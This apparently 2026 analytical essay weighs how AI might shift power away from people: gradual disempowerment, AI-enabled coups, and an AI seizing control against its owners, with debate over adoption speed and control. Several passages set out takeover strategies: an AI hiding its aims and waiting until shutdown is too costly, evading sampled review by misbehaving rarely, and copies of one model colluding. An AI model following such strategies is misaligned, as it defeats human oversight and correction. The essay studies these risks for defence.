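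Robots are improving very fast, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five collections of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. If that pace continued, within a year the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, at about $12 per task. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. A three-month trend is a weak basis for a forecast, but it would be rash to assume that an AI will depend on people for physical work for decades.

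Once one robot can replace a chip, its operator can copy the skill to every robot of that type. But factories have to build each robot, and people still make the motors, mine the metals and drive the trucks.

### People hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their power without any AI trying to take it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, spending, taxes and consent.
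2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that don't.
4. As people become less necessary, they lose the influence they would need to reverse the change.

Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain rich while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In a worse version of this scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

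This argument holds even if LeCun is right that AI won't want to dominate. Competition between users does the damage, even when every AI does exactly what its users ask. Hume described a related process in Britain. He thought a group with wealth but no official share of power would struggle to claim authority, while a group with even a small share could gradually extend it, as the House of Commons had. No constitution gives AI a share of power, but an official who lets a model decide which businesses get permits gives it one in practice.

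The last step is the weakest, because people who no longer work could still vote and own property, and obedient AI systems would carry out the laws they passed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate a decision haven't lost power if they can still overrule or replace the AI. Most pensioners do no paid work and many depend on the state for their income, yet politicians are often afraid to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that the state still needs those workers.

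The main objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that some remedies would make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, while the government would depend less on them for taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. These remedies do have risks, but voters have sometimes beaten powerful industries, and tobacco companies eventually faced strict laws.

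People can take decisions back more easily if they keep the skills to make them. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes can return to human planners next year, but after 20 years it may have none left. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, so this loss could begin before the AI is good enough to take over. AI progress could also stall before the whole process is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress.

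### A person rules without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. Past plotters needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom might have refused or warned the authorities. A head of state or company leader could replace many of those people with AI systems loyal to one person. The systems might hide this loyalty from everyone else, or the plotters might have sole access to the most capable models.

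LeCun's "supersmart-but-non-dominating" member of staff would be ideal for an aspiring dictator. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems under firm control wouldn't form their own power bases or challenge their leader out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. An AI with no interest in power could therefore make its owner a dictator, so docile AI is less reassuring than LeCun suggests.

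The argument is weakest where it requires physical force. No ruler in 2026 can replace an army with robots, which still struggle with tasks such as loading a dishwasher. AI can already help with surveillance, propaganda and administration, which might let a ruler manage with fewer officials, but soldiers could still refuse orders. Plotters who waited for better robots would have to acquire thousands of them and make them all obey one person, which would give other people time to object.

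Developers can also train AI systems to refuse. Google DeepMind tested its models with hundreds of dangerous robot requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model, according to 凤凰网科技. This training helps against outsiders who want to misuse a robot, but much less against an owner who controls the weights and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

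A ruler who no longer needs soldiers may still fail for another reason, which is that the AI might not stay loyal.

### Whether power goes to the AI or its owner

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with aims of its own would then have an unusually good chance to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that its developers had made it obedient. But it wouldn't guarantee that the AI would obey later orders, when the ruler would have even fewer people to turn to.

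The owner of an AI could keep legal title and the profits while the AI made nearly all the decisions. Monarchs have kept their thrones without holding power. The Merovingian kings kept their crown for decades after they lost control of the kingdom. In Japan, military rulers called shoguns governed for most of the period from 1192 to 1868 and left the emperors on the throne.

A more informative question is whether the owner could stop using the AI and carry on. Suppose a chief executive suspects that the AI running her company is hiding something. If her staff can run the company without it for a month, she can switch it off and investigate. But if the company would go bankrupt within a week, she will probably leave it on, even though she has the legal right to stop it. She also needs information from a source other than the AI. Reports from other copies of the model are poor evidence, because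 those copies may make the same mistakes or have the same aims.

By this test, owners clearly have power over AI in 2026. Companies replace their models every few months and still employ people who could do much of the work. Owners could lose this power gradually, as the Merovingian kings did, and might not notice until an order was not obeyed.

For people outside the company, an obedient AI with a bad owner could be as dangerous as a disobedient one. But a human dictator needs breathable air and food, grows old, and usually has relatives or friends whose welfare matters to him. A disobedient AI needs only the items in the table above, and robots may one day supply several of them.

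### An AI takes power against its owners' wishes

The most familiar fear is that an AI will act against everyone, including its owners. Like LeCun's critics, Sienicki and Sienicki think this could happen without hostility, if the AI sought power as a means to some other goal. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power.

They list several conditions for a disaster of this kind, including capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Speed and copying add a lot to capability. They may also help with persistence, because one copy can keep running when another stops. But they don't provide access to money, laboratories or weapons. People would have to grant that access, or the AI would have to steal it.

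Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens if AI's abilities grow faster than people's control over it. Nobody has a common scale for measuring those abilities and that control, so the gap can't be expressed as a number. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had a large margin to begin with.

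The argument is weakest on what happens after people notice the AI's actions. An AI might break into many computers before anyone responds, but it would then need those computers to keep running. The main objection is that an AI in open conflict with people would soon lose electricity, staff and money at every site they controlled, and that being much cleverer than the technicians wouldn't help once they had turned off the machines.

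The usual reply is that a capable AI would avoid open conflict. It could do useful work and wait while people handed it more decisions or a leader used it to replace human supporters. By the time it acted, switching it off might do too much damage, or robots might have taken over the work of the people who could refuse to cooperate. The mayors of the palace gained power in a similar way, though nobody suggests the early ones were following a plan. A takeover against the owners' wishes is therefore less plausible in 2026 than it would be once one of the other two processes was well under way.

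Waiting also has risks for the AI. If people had a 2% chance of discovering its plan each month, the plan would have about a 30% chance of staying secret for five years. Many copies would have to keep the secret, even though they share most new information in writing that people can read. Rival AIs might expose them, or the developer might replace the AI with a newer model that had different aims.

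## Allowing for institutions and rival AIs

Speed and copying give a group power only over others who lack them. A bank whose software reacts to prices in a thousandth of a second can beat a trader who reads them off a screen, but it has no advantage over another bank with the same software. The power AI brings therefore depends on who else has it and how quickly companies, laws and governments let anyone use it.

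### Dividing power among ten groups

Imagine ten companies or countries competing for influence. Each has a strength of 1, and its share of power is its strength divided by the total for all ten, so each starts with 10%. Suppose AI raises a group's strength to 20, of which its people contribute 1 and its AI 19. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who has AI | Share of each group with AI | Share of each group without AI | Part of the total strength that comes from people |
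| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 10% | 100% |
| One group | 69% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Three groups | 30% | 1.5% | 15% |
| All ten groups | 10% | – | 5% |

A group gains the most over its rivals when it alone has AI, but people's overall power relative to AI falls the most when every group has it. In the last row, no group has gained on any other, but AI supplies 95% of the strength. People stay in charge there only if they can still direct the AI.

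In practice, power isn't this closely tied to strength. A small country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one, and a programmer with 1,000 AI agents still has only one vote.

### One group has fast, copied AI

The best-known description of this case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues. As 80,000 Hours retells it, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed. A later model runs as 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and the company makes a year's progress every week. Its employees begin to defer to the model, as an out-of-touch board defers to its chief executive.

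A year's progress in a week is a 52-fold speedup, hardly more than the speed of a single copy would give. The scenario's estimate of what the extra copies add is therefore fairly cautious. The assumed speed of each copy is more doubtful, since agents tested in 2026 finished long desktop tasks only about two to six times faster than people.

In this case, the company gains power over its competitors and perhaps over its government. If its employees can no longer judge the model's work, the model also gains power over the company. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would get "unheard-of economic and military advantages".

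The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the model partway through that work, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

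If someone stole an AI model, two parties would have it, but a thief with a tenth of the owner's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

A single holder also has to act before others catch up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a rival six months behind on the same path has about a third as much as the leader. Within those six months, the leader must turn this large advantage into control of something that lasts, such as factories or an army. Meanwhile, a government that noticed could seize the data centres.

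### Several groups have it

If three companies have equally good AI, any two can join forces against the third and have twice its strength. None can easily dominate the others, and a customer or government that distrusts one company can switch to another. But all three gain power over everyone else. In the table, the share of power held by the seven groups without AI falls from 70% to about 10%.

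Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. Concentration could give a few organisations too much authority, while wide access makes powerful systems harder to monitor. They think the result depends on whether people can hold the users of AI to account and challenge their decisions.

Rivalry also makes it harder for anyone to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that leading developers have publicly said that the pace is too fast and that no company can slow down by itself. A company that spends an extra month testing each model may be safer but loses a month to its competitors. The balance that stops any company from dominating the others can therefore push all of them to take risks with their own AI.

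Having several AI companies may also provide less variety than it seems to. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. This assumes all copies of a model have the same goals. Paliskara and colleagues found that copies working for different users can act against each other, so ten million copies need not behave like ten people. But if training gave one of the ten models a dangerous flaw, all million of its copies would have it.

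### Everyone has it

Suppose two companies negotiate a supply contract. Human negotiators exchange one offer a day and agree after 20 days. If both companies instead use AI agents that exchange one offer a minute, the agents agree after 20 minutes, perhaps before either manager has finished reading the first offer. Neither company gains power over the other, but their managers lose the chance to step in.

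A manager could insist on approving every offer, but the other company might then take its business to someone faster. Switching off the AI could also lose business, because competitors would leave theirs on.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that control over AI "is not taken; it is given away", which is truer of this case than of the other two. According to the paper, any workable arrangement needs identifiable people with defined authority to act. In the contract example, each company could name a manager who must sign any deal above a million dollars, so the agents would wait for one signature instead of 20.

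People who can't check everything can still check a sample. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a manager has time to review 20, each decision has a 2% chance of being reviewed. If the AI misbehaves in 100 decisions, there is about an 87% chance that the manager reviews at least one of them. An AI that waits and misbehaves only once has a 2% chance of having that decision reviewed, so a person needs to approve each of the most important decisions.

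Scale can also do harm when nobody is seeking power. An essay from the publisher O'Reilly argues that when employers discriminated against women and minorities in the past, a person had to reject each applicant, whereas AI can reject them in bulk. If 60 out of 100 employers use the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects loses 60 chances at once, even though no employer intended to have that much influence over anyone's career.

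### How evenly AI is spread in late 2026

The world is currently closest to the case with several holders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind.

Chips are less evenly spread than skills. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both ran the same model equally efficiently, the American site could run about 14 copies for every one at the Chinese site. This compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many. Still, publishing a model's weights does little to even out how many copies people can run, because downloaders have to find their own chips.

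Anthropic and OpenAI are probably further ahead of everyone else than their public models suggest. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A government that plans its defences around the public models may therefore be preparing for weaker systems than it could face.

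The leading AI companies may also be getting further ahead of their rivals. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research.

When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a rival further behind. If the pace doubles, a rival six months behind Anthropic is missing as much progress as a rival 12 months behind was before. This would be true even if the rival sped up just as much and stayed six months behind. However, METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check how far ahead the company is.

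### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this kind of comparison gives too much weight to what AI can do and too little to how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and whose effects depend on the society that adopts it. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

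Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they trace most of it to shared knowledge, tools and organisations, but they conclude, more reassuringly, that AI is the latest of these tools and will add to the power of the people who use it. In October 2026, Narayanan made this case on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The show introduced it as the view that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map.

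*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) puts a related argument into mathematical terms. Let *I* be an agent's intelligence, *K* its knowledge and *C* its control over things such as budgets, staff and armies, each from 0 to 1. The paper wants intelligence to have no effect without both knowledge and control, and control to have some effect even without the other two. A simple formula that does this is

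- impact = IKC + KC + C, or C(1 + K + IK).

A dull, ignorant ruler with full control (*I* = 0.2, *K* = 0.2, *C* = 1) scores 1.24. A brilliant, well-informed adviser with little control (*I* = 1, *K* = 1, *C* = 0.1) scores 0.3. This fits the paper's historical example of leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm. But control is a fixed input in the formula. If the adviser used intelligence and knowledge to raise *C* to 0.5, the adviser would score 1.5 and overtake the ruler. People mainly disagree about whether an AI could do that, which can't be determined from the formula.

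### Speed limits on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product well, and argue that something slows down every stage. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, list the obstacles:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | A language model | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
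| Innovation | A code editor that uses the model | Products need to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | Companies reorganise around the product | Learning, safety, habits, laws |

The two researchers listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because a complicated model is hard to test for every situation that might arise. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

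Even popular products can have small effects at first. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan also cites Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts still show the profession growing for decades, though nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

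If he is right, a hundred thousand copies of an excellent radiologist would have little power over a hospital until its procedures, its insurance and probably the law changed. Running the copies faster wouldn't speed up those changes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position and announced STABL, a research organisation to pursue it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

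Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They accept this and ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. That is sensible for medicine, but it weakens the limits as protection against AI. People can remove delays to get new drugs, cheaper legal advice or faster permits, and each delay they remove also lets AI act sooner. In response, Kapoor and colleagues propose making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence.

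### The reply on speed and adoption

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied to the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group's broadest claim is that in two to ten years AI will be improving itself so fast that calculations about what it can't do will no longer matter. The group also answers the arguments about adoption one by one, and some of these answers are good even if that forecast is wrong.

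The reply argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. Any doctor can open a chatbot without waiting the years a hospital may take to approve a sepsis tool. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement, and another found that use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. This is strong evidence that AI's advice can spread quickly, but weaker evidence about AI's power, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

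The AI Futures Project says work hours are a poor measure of importance. In 2025, news reports pointed out that four popular chatbots proposed the same tariff formula the Trump administration had used, and suggested that the administration had taken it from one. The government denied it. But an official could have got such a formula in one short session, and it would have affected more people than thousands of hours of drafting routine emails.

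The reply's best point is that AI can matter without everyone adopting it. The reply names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the key adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Even if most of a country's hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, its president's staff could use it for everything, and the president's office has far more power than its share of the country's work hours.

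The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI could learn as quickly once it makes better use of data. That comparison leaves out the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning to see and move.

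Proving that an AI driver is safe takes longer than teaching it to drive. If people have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a new system needs roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years, and 10,000 cars would take less than four months. Copying the system into more cars can therefore shorten the test, but only if society allows 10,000 cars on the road before anyone knows they are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should accept that kind of risk.

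Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the AI Futures Project on AI research than they seem. They expected AI's role in it to grow gradually, with no single moment when AI began to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there may be no such moment, but compares the growth to Mount Everest, where each step is only a little lower than the last but the slope is still too steep to ski. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this growth is speeding up, at least for tasks that are easy to score.

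Kapoor and colleagues reply that progress on such tasks is little evidence of progress on open-ended work, where they see a "growing chasm". They asked expert reviewers to judge research papers written by leading AI agents, and the reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If the gap lasts, AI will gain more power from breaking into computers than from planning a country's future.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that people are already near that limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since forecasters have kept improving. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were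 statistically tied, after a 20-point gap in spring 2025. The prediction about forecasting hasn't failed yet, but such rapid progress gives little reason to expect the bots to stop at the human level.

### Whether control is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control a superintelligence in ways other than confining it or approving everything it does. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use and give it only the access its task requires. Other defences work outside the model. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

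The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, and that they give people more time. It doubts they would work against a much more capable AI. It compares the problem to that of intelligence agencies, which have excellent computer security but still need to know whether their own staff are spies. A company can limit an AI's access to its payroll, but even that access may be too much if the AI wants to cause harm and understands the system better than its managers do.

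Recent evidence gives some support to both sides. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Microsoft AI has published a code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. It also cites a warning from a United Nations scientific panel that preventing a critical incident today offers no assurance that people can control more capable systems. A rule against resisting shutdown is worth having, but a developer has to find out whether the model will follow it when the stakes are high, which is what worries the AI Futures Project.

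### Good AIs against bad ones

LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that if an AI behaved badly, whether by accident or design, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with people. He also wants companies to publish their models' weights, so that no small group controls the technology.

Good AIs can keep harmful ones in check only if they have enough chips and access. If a single company has far better AI than anyone else, no one is strong enough to police it. If several groups have comparable AI, defenders start with advantages. They own the systems they protect, can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and can buy chips openly, while criminals and runaway AIs have to steal computing power or rent it under false names.

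But an equal speedup doesn't always help both sides equally. Suppose a flaw in hospital software becomes public. Attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit it. The software company needs 10 days to write a fix, and hospitals need another 20 to test and install it. The hospitals are exposed for 10 days, from day 20 to day 30. If AI makes the attackers and the software company ten times faster but hospitals still need 20 days, the attack is ready on day 2 and the fix is in place on day 21, so the exposure nearly doubles to 19 days.

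If the hospitals also used AI and tested the fix in two days, they would be exposed for only one day. LeCun's defence can therefore work, but it may require institutions to let AI change important systems with little human checking. An attacker who tampered with the fix would then reach every hospital just as quickly.

The defenders also need to fail on different attacks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attack exploits a blind spot shared by all AI models, and otherwise each type of model independently misses it 10% of the time. One guard model then misses 14.5% of attacks. Two different models together miss about 6%, and five miss about 5%, because adding models doesn't help with the shared blind spot. Five copies of the same model still miss 14.5% if they always fail together.

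David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, also favours variety. According to StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, he thinks a coalition of 5 to 31 aligned AI centres of power, with different weights and instructions, could defend against a rogue AI. Models from different companies would surely be a safer defence than copies of one model, but their errors are probably still correlated because the companies train them on much of the same internet text.

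An AI guard may also sympathise with the AI it is guarding. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were mostly copies of one model helped each other partly because they saw each other as peers. Companies would be unwise to rely only on a model's own copies to supervise it. When AI systems on every side act too fast for people to follow, people have to trust the good AIs to identify the bad ones. Courts can examine what human police did, and they would need a way to examine what these AIs did without relying entirely on the AIs' own account.

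### When AIs far outnumber people

Kokotajlo discussed such a world in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will suddenly accelerate its own development and become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence safe requires a global treaty.

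Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most about whether AI can speed up its own development without more chips or real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate and weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that better AI would keep finding ways to get much more out of the same computers.

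This affects which of the three cases they find likely. If Kokotajlo is right, the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind within months, and a handful of models could end up running everything. He expects people to lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially. In an earlier Epoch AI discussion, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett moved away from stories about a single all-powerful AI and towards accounts of economic forces, many decentralised agents, and a society that changes along with them. In that world, AIs might do most of the work and still depend on trade, property and law, as people do now.

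Being outnumbered need not be fatal for people. Children and pensioners rely on workers who could overpower them, but they usually come to no harm because the workers care about them and the law protects them. Both protections could weaken if AIs came to run the economy and the courts. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. An AI may stop being kind once people can no longer retrain it, but training that works now is at least some evidence that developers can shape what an AI cares about.

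Their forecasts also leave people very different amounts of time to prepare. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AIs that can beat any video game on Steam. His median date for full automation is 2040. A legislature could pass and revise several AI laws by 2040, but it might not pass its first by the end of 2027.
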